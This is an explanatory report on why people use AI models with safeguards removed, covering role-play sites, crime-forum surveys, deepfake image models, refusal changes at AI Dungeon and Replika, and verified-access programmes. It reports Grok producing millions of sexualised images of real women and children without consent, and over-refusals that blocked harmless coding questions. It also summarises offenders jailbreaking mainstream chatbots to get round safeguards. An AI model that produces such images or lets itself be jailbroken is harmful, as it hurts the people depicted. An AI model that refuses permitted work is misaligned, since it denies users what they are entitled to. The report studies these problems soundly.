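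Websites reach people who would never install a model themselves. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 sites ran on unsafeguarded models. Some sites offered more than one service: 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered unrestricted chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual stories. The sample probably overstates the share offering role-play, because the researchers found some of the sites they checked in two directories of sexual chatbots.

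About 70% of the 52 sites charged for credits or a subscription. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. The researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying, which they treat as a minimum. Those customers could have used a mainstream chatbot for free, so a lower price alone would not win them back. About 70% of the sites also let users choose a safeguarded or closed model, which suggests that many customers don't need an unsafeguarded one for everything.

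### Role-play and adult fiction

OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to hundreds of models from different developers, has the best data on actual use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its traffic up to November 2025, measuring use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Role-play made up about 52% of open-weight models' tokens, and programming 15% to 20%.

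Those figures cover all open-weight models, including the many that still have their safeguards. They also measure the amount of text, not the number of people, and role-play conversations can be very long. The data doesn't include models that people run on their own computers.

Most role-play may not be sexual. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If open-weight models alone had the same proportions, adult role-play would make up about 8% of their use (15.4% of the 52% that is role-play).

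The true share could be higher. The software that assigned these categories read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it could misclassify a story that starts as an adventure and later becomes something else. It also sampled only users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and people with embarrassing requests had good reason to decline.

The models' descriptions point to more sexual use. Lin and colleagues searched them for stated purposes and found sexual role-play in 30% and sexual stories in 20%, with some descriptions mentioning both. But publishers write these descriptions, and a model advertised for role-play may have no users.

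Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players are drawn to open-weight models because content filters restrict those models less. They didn't test this, and most of them work at OpenRouter, which profits from sending traffic to many different models. Their data do show that closed models can meet much of the demand, since these models handled about 70% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter in May 2025. By late 2025 that share had fallen to 42%, but the data can't show whether refusals, prices or better open-weight models were responsible.

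### Cost, privacy and customisation

People have other reasons to run a model themselves. They may want to avoid paying for each request, keep their data on their own computers or adapt the model to a particular task. Aubakirova and colleagues say that many developers run open-weight models on their own machines to save money on coding. More than half of the repositories that Sokhansanj found used a file format designed for home computers. Hugging Face valued keeping an attacker's data in-house when it investigated the break-in to its systems.

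An unsafeguarded model costs about as much to run as the ordinary open-weight model it came from, and it keeps data just as private. Cost and privacy can therefore explain why someone chooses an open-weight model over a commercial service, but not why they choose a version without safeguards. Some people may take whichever version is easiest to install. The rest must want something that the version without safeguards does and the original does not.

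A cheaper safeguarded service might win over many people who use open-weight models to save money, but most of them may never have used an unsafeguarded model. The number of people using open-weight models could therefore fall a long way while the number using unsafeguarded models barely changes.

Customisation is harder to separate from the removal of safeguards, because the same retraining can do both. A model retrained on erotic fiction learns the style of the genre and also stops refusing to write it. Lin and colleagues compared what the 52 websites offered with the stated purposes of the models behind them, and found a close match in 85% of cases. Developers were apparently choosing specialised models, so a general chatbot that refused less often might not satisfy them.

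### Lawful requests that services refuse

Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models, or 12% of their total, that publishers had made for professional tasks in unrestricted coding, security testing and answering medical questions. They explain that such requests are more likely to trigger refusals, which developers created these models to avoid. This is the clearest sign in the supply data that over-refusal creates demand for unsafeguarded models.

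It is hard to tell how much of this demand is lawful. Testing a computer system for weaknesses is legal with the owner's permission and usually a crime without it, but users can ask a model the same questions in both cases. Lin and colleagues classified all ten purposes they found as malicious, including medical advice and mental health, so their labels don't help separate lawful demand from unlawful demand.

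The largest category is the least informative about why people use these models. About 44% of the models were advertised as producing general content without restrictions, a label that could overlap with more specific ones, and general chatbots were the largest group in 10a Labs's count of applications. People who use these general-purpose tools may want a particular answer that a service refused, be curious, or object to refusals on principle. A service that corrected its over-refusals would satisfy some of them, but not those who want a model that never refuses.

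### Sexual images of real people

Some people alter image models to produce pictures of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied a platform where users share these altered models. It found 34,439 that their creators had labelled as depicting a celebrity, which were downloaded 14.9 million times in total between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of these people were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

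In a separate sample from two platforms, the researchers identified 2,083 variants made to depict real people, and 96% of them depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people had consented.

The number of these variants that people use for sexual images is uncertain. Creators tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants as "sexy" and well under 1% as nude or explicit. But the platform banned sexual pictures of real people, so creators had a reason to leave such tags off. Among the 100 most downloaded variants, 14 depicted performers in pornography. Someone who downloads a variant could make thousands of images or none, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that nobody can count the images because people make them on their own computers.

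A responsible service can't compete for this demand, because it has to refuse what these users want. When a mainstream service offers it, people use it on a large scale. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Hughes, Collier and Thomas report in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) that this led to calls to ban the platform. They contrast it with the specialist work of adapting a model, since Grok's users needed no technical skill. Weakening the safeguard against such images might draw some people away from altered image models, but it would also let everyone else make these images.

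### Do offenders need unsafeguarded models?

Hughes and colleagues also made the broadest study of how offenders use AI. They drew on an archive of more than 100 million posts on crime forums and chat channels, selecting 97,895 discussions that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely. They found that offenders had mostly adopted mainstream products.

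Sellers advertised chatbots for criminals as having no safeguards. Forum members often asked for free access to these products, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully to learn hacking or write working tools. After one well-known product was withdrawn, people who claimed to have developed it said a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better.

From early 2024, discussion moved from these products to jailbreaking mainstream models. Jailbreaking also became harder, and by late 2024 forum members were complaining that working methods were difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working. Hughes and colleagues describe these models as slower, much less useful and demanding to run. They conclude that safeguards are making it harder for inexperienced offenders to use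 AI at scale.

Many offenders don't need to get around safeguards. Skilled programmers on the forums used ordinary chatbots to find errors and write routine code, much as they would in a lawful job. Hughes and colleagues found the largest effects in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a smaller study of 163 discussions on 21 forums between January and July 2025. ChatGPT came up in about half of the discussions that mentioned legal AI products. Fifty discussions were about products made for crime, but many of those products only resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak. Some apparent demand for models without safeguards is therefore demand for jailbroken mainstream models.

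The same study found that offenders worried about mainstream providers storing and monitoring their conversations. They also worried that the operators of criminal services might keep records or steal from them. Running a model on their own computer avoids both risks, so the most careful offenders may be the most likely to use one and the least likely to discuss it.

Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three crime forums and found only 32 that involved unsafeguarded models they had identified. Since they searched for the models by name, they would have missed sellers who didn't name the model. Twenty of the 32 listings promoted applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build one.

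Talk about AI may also exaggerate its role in crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts discussions on a dark-web forum into six stages of fraud. The early stages, such as acquiring skills and techniques, contained 86% of the content about AI. Carrying out the fraud and collecting the money accounted for only eight of more than 1,000 mentions. People may say less about a fraud they are committing than about one they are planning, so this doesn't prove that AI is rarely used in the later stages.

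Security companies sell protection against these threats, but they give a similar account. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that attackers mainly use AI to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting fraudulent messages. ReliaQuest also reports that offenders are losing interest in purpose-built criminal models and turning to unsafeguarded open-weight models and jailbroken mainstream ones.

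The forums leave out important groups. Hughes and colleagues did not study organised crime or governments, and successful offenders have little reason to share their methods. Hughes and colleagues do cite a report in which Anthropic described espionage groups using coding assistants to run common hacking tools at larger scale, and a rebuttal based on a high failure rate. Reports like Anthropic's can show that offenders use mainstream services, but a provider can't see what those people do with models on their own computers.

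Child sexual abuse material is an exception to the general pattern. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that abuse communities retrain models themselves, partly to get around restrictions. Their description of offline models as weak may be out of date, since the best open-weight models are now only about three months behind the leading models, although the largest are too big for most home computers.

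### Which users could a safeguarded service win?

None of these studies asked people why they had chosen an unsafeguarded model, so the size of each group is unknown. Many people probably have more than one motive. Someone who writes erotic fiction may also want privacy, which a service that permits the fiction but stores the text would not provide.

| Motive | Evidence of demand | Could a cheaper or easier safeguarded service satisfy it? |
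|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Developers run open-weight models to save money, but this doesn't explain choosing one without safeguards | Yes, though many of these users may not be using unsafeguarded models |
| Privacy or offline use | Over half of Sokhansanj's repositories use a format made for home computers | Mostly not, because the provider handles the data. An ordinary open-weight model could |
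| Customisation | Websites choose models made for their purpose in 85% of cases | Partly, if the provider lets users adapt its model |
| Lawful requests that services refuse | 12% of the models found by Lin and colleagues are for coding, security or medicine | Yes, if it corrects over-refusals. A lower price would not help |
| Adult fiction and role-play | 37 of 52 websites offer sexual role-play | Yes, if the provider allows it, but never for sexual content involving children |
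| Sexual images of real people | 14.9 million downloads of variants depicting real people, for sexual and other uses | No, because it must refuse to make them without consent |
| Crime | Offenders on forums mostly use mainstream services | Only for tasks that look harmless. It must refuse the rest |

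## Do price and ease of use decide which AI models people choose?

Price alone did not decide which models software developers chose in 2025. On one large marketplace, they sent about 80% of their traffic to closed models that cost several times as much as open-weight ones. By mid-2026, open-weight models had most of that marketplace's traffic. These figures are the closest AI equivalent to the streaming studies, but they cover open-weight models in general, and none of the studies measures how price or convenience affects the use of models without safeguards.

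### Why developers paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Any company with enough computing power can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps prices low. Sixteen companies offered the same DeepSeek model, for example. That summer, developers paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed ones. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

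The difference in quality between open-weight and closed models was small by the usual measures. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight models people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Some open-weight models were both better and cheaper. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more.

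To compare similar models, Nagle and Yue estimated

log tokens(m) = β₁ × log price(m) + β₂ × test scores(m) + β₃ × open(m) + error(m)

for each model m in July 2025. The coefficient β₃ came out between −1.0 and −2.1, depending on which tests and controls they included. Open-weight models therefore had 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones, although some versions of the estimate were not statistically significant.

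Something other than price and test scores kept developers with closed models. The study lists possible reasons but doesn't test them. Developers may have adapted their software to one model, or may want a supplier they can hold responsible. Tests may miss qualities that matter in daily use. Some companies wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors. Difficulty of installation can't be the reason, because OpenRouter offers open-weight and closed models through the same interface.

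Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to cheaper and better open-weight models would have saved buyers about $25 billion in 2025. They assume that OpenRouter, which has roughly 1% of the market, is typical of the rest. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. More importantly for safeguards, the study leaves out chatbot subscriptions, models that people run on their own computers and retrained models. Most unsafeguarded models fall into the last two groups.

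### How much use responds to price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used OpenRouter data and records from Microsoft's cloud service. They found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Estimating how users respond to price is harder, because better models both cost more and attract more users. They got around this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. For host i, model m and day t, they estimated

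log tokens(i, m, t) = β × log price(i, m, t) + speed and other features + model-day(m, t) + host-model(i, m) + error(i, m, t).

The model-day term accounts for anything that made a model more popular on a given day, and the host-model term accounts for lasting differences between hosts. The estimate of β was −1.11, so a host that charged 1% less served about 1.1% more tokens.

Part of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host and favours cheap ones unless the developer picks one. Moving between hosts of an identical model also takes a developer almost no effort, so people should respond less to a price difference between two different models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across different models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that comparison doesn't remove differences in quality, which probably hide some of the effect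 of price. Neither estimate measures how many people would leave an open-weight model if a closed one became cheaper.

Quality also matters more for some purposes than for others. Programmers on OpenRouter used models close to the best available, while role-players mostly used considerably weaker ones. Role-play is one of the main visible uses of unsafeguarded models, so a mainstream service may attract few role-players by being more capable.

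New models often gained users without taking them from competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its users came almost entirely from the previous Claude model. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to increase total use. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports as a general finding that demand for a new model rarely comes from other companies' users. It compares use in the 20 days before and after each release, so it would miss slower switching, and it has no unaffected group for comparison.

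Market share is a poor measure of displacement, because a model's share can fall even when its use does not. Demirer and colleagues report that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as new closed models from xAI became popular. The most popular of these caused no immediate fall in the use of other models, but added so much traffic that their share shrank. The 45% figure is doubtful, because Nagle and Yue found a share of no more than about 30% on the same marketplace that summer.

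Microsoft's records suggest that habit matters too. In any given month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their requests to one. In the earlier cost example, the user takes each refused request to another model. If people behave like these firms, many won't do that, which favours whichever service they already use. But switching is easier for a person, who can open another chat window, than for a firm, which has to test a new model before building it into a product.

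### The shift to open-weight models in 2026

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated weekly use on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens. The closed models in the table are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
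| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the four companies' share fell by almost two-thirds, while use of their closed models nearly tripled. The rest includes closed models from other companies but is probably mostly open-weight. The investor Tunguz put the open-weight share of OpenRouter at 69% in June.

Open-weight models were already much cheaper in 2025, so low prices alone can't explain the timing. The models had also improved. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes a similar shift on the company's gateway, which connects businesses' applications to AI models. Open-weight models went from 11% of tokens in April to 36% in July, but accounted for only 8.6% of spending. Anthropic received 65% of the spending for 30% of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times the average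 price of other companies' tokens, even though customers can switch models by changing one line of code.

Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how good a model the task requires, then choose by price among the models that qualify. The pattern of spending fits this, although Vercel did not ask buyers how they chose. If so, a price cut wins customers mainly from models that do the same job, and making a safeguarded model cheaper would probably do little to attract people whose requests it refuses.

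The shift may also involve fewer people than the percentages suggest. Requests to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to an earlier Kimi model, because customers used it for long automated tasks. A few such customers can noticeably change the totals. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds that OpenRouter's buyers are the most price-sensitive part of the market. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and everyone who uses a chatbot through its developer's own website or app.

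### What the alternatives cost

Pirated films and music were free, while legal copies usually cost money. The leading AI chatbots, by contrast, have free versions with usage limits, while running a capable model at home takes a powerful computer and some skill. Hosted open-weight models, however, need no special hardware, and their tokens are often the cheapest.

Suppose someone sends 300 requests a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That makes 0.3 million tokens each way. At the July 2026 prices that Taboga lists, the cost would be:

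| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 300 requests | Full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.74 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2.40 | $640 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $5.40 | $2,437 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $9.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $10.50 | $3,443 |
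| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $18.00 | $5,631 |

The last column shows the cost of running each model through the same set of tests, compiled by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. This is a better guide to the cost of finished work than the price per token, because models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. The closed Grok 4.5 cost less to run through the tests than the open-weight GLM-5.2, although Grok's tokens cost more.

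If a free chatbot covers all 300 requests, even GLM-5.2 can't be cheaper. A home computer bought only for this purpose would have to cost less than $63 to be cheaper than GLM-5.2 over three years, not counting electricity, so few people would buy one to save money. Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity, but gets a much weaker model. 10a Labs found that 41% of the unsafeguarded models and related files in its count had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. By comparison, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

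Price matters more to heavy users. At 100 times the volume, far beyond what a free version would allow, GLM-5.2 would cost $174 a month and Claude Fable 5 $1,800. Taboga cites a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Nothing suggests that Lindy wanted a model without safeguards.

Hosted unsafeguarded models can be cheap too. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells access to both leading mainstream models and an unsafeguarded one. It charges 20 cents per million input tokens for the unsafeguarded model, a seventh of GLM-5.2's price. For the person with 300 requests, the input would cost six cents a month. When one option is free and the other costs almost nothing, price gives people little reason to prefer either, and refusals, quality and privacy are likely to matter more.

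### Did easier installation lead to more applications?

Ease of use is one advantage large AI companies keep when competitors publish good models. Taboga argues that customers buy a working service, which includes search, connections to other software, fast servers and customer support as well as the model's weights. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

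The only evidence about convenience and unsafeguarded models comes from 10a Labs. In mid-2024, developers published about 30 new applications a month on GitHub that used or recommended such models. By late 2025, they were publishing 140 to 188 a month. The growth sped up in mid-2025, as a popular program for installing models with a single command matured. The surge in the number of unsafeguarded models began only in November, so it can't have started the growth in applications.

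Other details suggest that convenience matters. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the installation program, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's presence in the program's standard catalogue.

But the timing could be a coincidence. Open-weight models were improving throughout 2025, and AI coding assistants were making applications easier to write. The installation program also improved gradually, so there is no single date to compare use before and after. A popular family of models may have entered the catalogue because developers already wanted it. A better test would compare these applications with those built on ordinary open-weight models. If both grew at the same rate, the cause would be something they shared, which could be easier installation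 but could equally be the coding assistants. 10a Labs did not make that comparison, and it counted applications rather than users.

If convenience did drive the growth, it worked against safeguarded services. Suppose a one-command installation cuts the $50 setup cost in the earlier example to $5. A user whose service has corrected four of its five monthly refusals would then recover the cost in three months instead of more than two years. Correcting over-refusals would do much less to stop people from getting an unsafeguarded model.

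## What happened when AI services changed what they refuse and whom they trust?

AI companies have several times started refusing requests they used to accept. Users protested and some left, but there are no counts of how many left or how many of them turned to models without safeguards. The only large numbers come from a service that began refusing less. In January 2026, X's chatbot Grok was turning photographs of women into sexual pictures for anyone who asked, and it posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

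### AI Dungeon's rushed filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player goes along. It appeared in late 2019 and had more than a million players about six weeks later, according to Utah Business. Latitude, the start-up behind it, depended on OpenAI for its language models. In 2021, OpenAI changed its rules to prohibit content depicting the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it agreed with the rule but had very little time to enforce it. OpenAI's filters would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence in general, so Latitude rushed out a simple filter of its own that April.

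The filter made obvious mistakes. TechSpot reported that it blocked the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Latitude's moderators would also read many of the flagged stories, which players had thought were private. A researcher quoted by Vice estimated that almost half of the players were involved in adult stories. Latitude declined to give its own figures, according to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database. Players objected to both over-refusal and the loss of privacy, and a more accurate filter would have fully resolved only the over-refusal.

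The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. The drop shows how angry players were but not how many left, because people can give a game one star and keep playing it. Some players moved to rival story-writing services such as NovelAI, and others began running open models on their own computers, but nobody counted either group. The open models of 2021 were much weaker than OpenAI's, so the players who left gave up a good deal of quality, as many role-players on OpenRouter later did.

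In August 2021, Latitude found a way to make fewer mistakes while still using OpenAI's models. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, when a player's request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models answered it so the game could continue. Latitude still banned sexual content involving children. We don't know whether the players who had left came back, so this case can't show whether AI users are as hard to win back as Danaher and colleagues feared former iTunes customers would be.

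### Companions that changed overnight

In February 2023, Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, stopped companions from taking part in erotic role-play. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes one affected user, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had spent three years in a romantic and sexual relationship with a companion called Lily Rose. According to The Decoder, the company's head, Eugenia Kuyda, told reporters she didn't see how to make the app both unfiltered and safe for everyone. Italy's data protection authority had also taken action against Replika that month.

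Viewers who lost NBC's programmes could find the same episodes on pirate sites, but Replika users could not find the same companion on another app. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Such attachment could keep people on a service that has begun to refuse their requests. It could also drive them away, because many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with a stranger.

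Tong later reported that Replika had partly reversed the change in response to the protest. Customers who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version, but newer customers could not. People who joined in the last week of January were probably similar to those who joined in the first week of February, except that only the January group could have erotic role-play again. If more of the February group cancelled, the difference would be an estimate of how many users the restriction drove away. Replika has the records to make this comparison, but it would need a survey to find out where those users went.

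Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters that anyone can create, restricted access by age rather than by content. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and lowered that limit in later weeks. The company also introduced age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the ban took effect.

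The evidence about what teenagers did next is anecdotal. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes one who "cried over it for days". A teenager in that position could give up chatbots, lie about their age or find another companion app. Nobody knows how many switched apps, which matters a great deal because those who moved to one with weaker safeguards could be less protected than before.

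A developer of open-weight models has less power to change what people use. When Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image model Stable Diffusion in November 2022, it had filtered sexual images out of the training data. People who disliked the change could keep running the previous version on their own computers. The companies behind AI Dungeon and Replika could impose their changes on everyone at once because the models ran on servers they controlled.

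### Making a refusal cost less

In June 2026, Anthropic used much the same remedy as Latitude. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a request to the new model, Fable 5, triggered safeguards on subjects such as cybersecurity, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and expected them to catch some harmless requests. It reported that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

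This could keep users from leaving. In the earlier cost example, a refusal cost the user $2, while a weaker answer from a home model cost 30 cents. If the answer from Opus 4.8 is just 20 cents worse than the one from Fable 5, the user no longer gains by taking that request to a home model. But Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, so the remedy doesn't help with requests that both models refuse.

Users also differ widely in how often they trigger the safeguards, which the 5% average doesn't show. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write letters may never trigger them, while someone who studies malicious code may do so every day. Security professionals are among the people best able to install a model of their own. So even if the average refusal rate is low, the users who could leave most easily may have a strong reason to do so.

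Some mistaken refusals affect people who don't work in security. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a developer describes asking Anthropic's coding assistant in April about new configuration options in a common programming tool. The cybersecurity safeguards blocked the question. The error message suggested applying for an exemption or switching to an older Claude model, either of which would have kept the developer as an Anthropic customer.

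It is unclear how often over-refusal makes people switch, because Kireyev's conversation logs don't show where users went after being refused. Hugging Face did switch, but its account doesn't suggest that anyone had removed the safeguards from the model it chose. An ordinary open-weight model may refuse less than a commercial service, so users who leave because of refusals won't necessarily end up with a model without safeguards.

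### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to testing whether a mainstream service could draw users seeking sexual role-play away from models without safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The company delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, Android Authority reported. In September the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

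An adult mode requires a reliable way to tell adults from children, and OpenAI has kept working on one in order to restrict young users. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that from August the company would try to place all of them in a more restricted version automatically. OpenAI could one day use the same age estimates to offer everyone else an adult version, but that would not resolve the objections about attachment.

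If OpenAI had launched the mode in a few countries first, researchers could have compared visits to sexual role-play sites there with visits elsewhere, as in the piracy studies. Without a launch, the claim that a mainstream service could win over users of those sites rests on closed models' already large share of role-play on OpenRouter, and most of that role-play may not be sexual.

### Grok's nine days

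In late 2025, xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, introduced an image-editing feature. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publish the altered picture. Requests surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

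The New York Times, where they work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, separately estimated how many of the pictures were sexual:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
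| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both used AI models to classify the pictures, and the Times reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH's broad definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would have included Musk's picture of himself. Neither total is therefore a count of images made without consent, although a great many of the requests were to undress women in ordinary photographs.

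CCDH also estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. It based this estimate on 101 such images in its sample, each representing about 230 in the total. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging from a picture whether someone is a child adds further uncertainty.

Most of this activity was probably new, rather than moved from other tools. Even if all 311,762 images in the earlier period were sexual, the number of sexual images still rose almost sixfold, by about 1.5 million. For the total across all tools to stay the same, people would have had to make 1.5 million fewer sexual images elsewhere in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. This comparison is loose, because videos take more work than images and nobody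 knows how many images people make privately. But it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for people switching from other tools to explain the surge.

The feature removed nearly all the costs in Godinho de Matos and colleagues' model. It was free, needed no installation or skill, and worked on a site that people already had open. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said that earlier "nudifying" tools had never had this reach or ease of use. Musk's posts also advertised it to a huge audience, and Grok published the results, so other users could see what they could ask for. We can't tell from the surge how much each of these factors contributed.

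On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. People may not have wanted to pay or to have a payment card linked to their requests. Interest may also have been fading already, and there was no unaffected group to compare with. On 14 January, X stopped the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

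The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, which went on producing sexual images in private. The counts include only what Grok posted publicly on X, so they would miss images made by anyone who moved to the app, and it is unknown how far the total number of images fell. Harm did fall, because fewer people saw such pictures in their feeds and fewer women had them posted under their photographs. Several countries banned Grok altogether, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

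A company that competes for users also has a commercial reason to allow such things. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. A company that looked only at how many people it attracted would have considered those days a success.

### Looser safeguards for people who prove who they are

Verified access avoids that problem by loosening safeguards only for people the provider has checked. Anthropic does this by selling the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only by application, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per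 million output tokens.

Security professionals can do little of the riskier work with Anthropic's models without verification. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", because the skills needed to find and fix a weakness can also be used to exploit it. Anyone can still use the models to review code, fix known problems or sort security alerts. For other security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access. A "red team" in the table is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses.

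| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
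| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applying for the lowest level needs a paid subscription, a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the ID and selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they protect their accounts in specified ways, since anyone who stole an approved account would get its looser safeguards.

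To get Red Team Access, an established testing firm must show either a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. All applicants at this level must also carry out background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for Specialized Access. Anthropic still forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

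OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added higher levels for people who could show that they work in cyber defence. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

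OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, finds weaknesses attackers could exploit and helps fix them. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use the model when OpenAI released it in November. Professionals OpenAI has already verified may therefore still lack its best tool.

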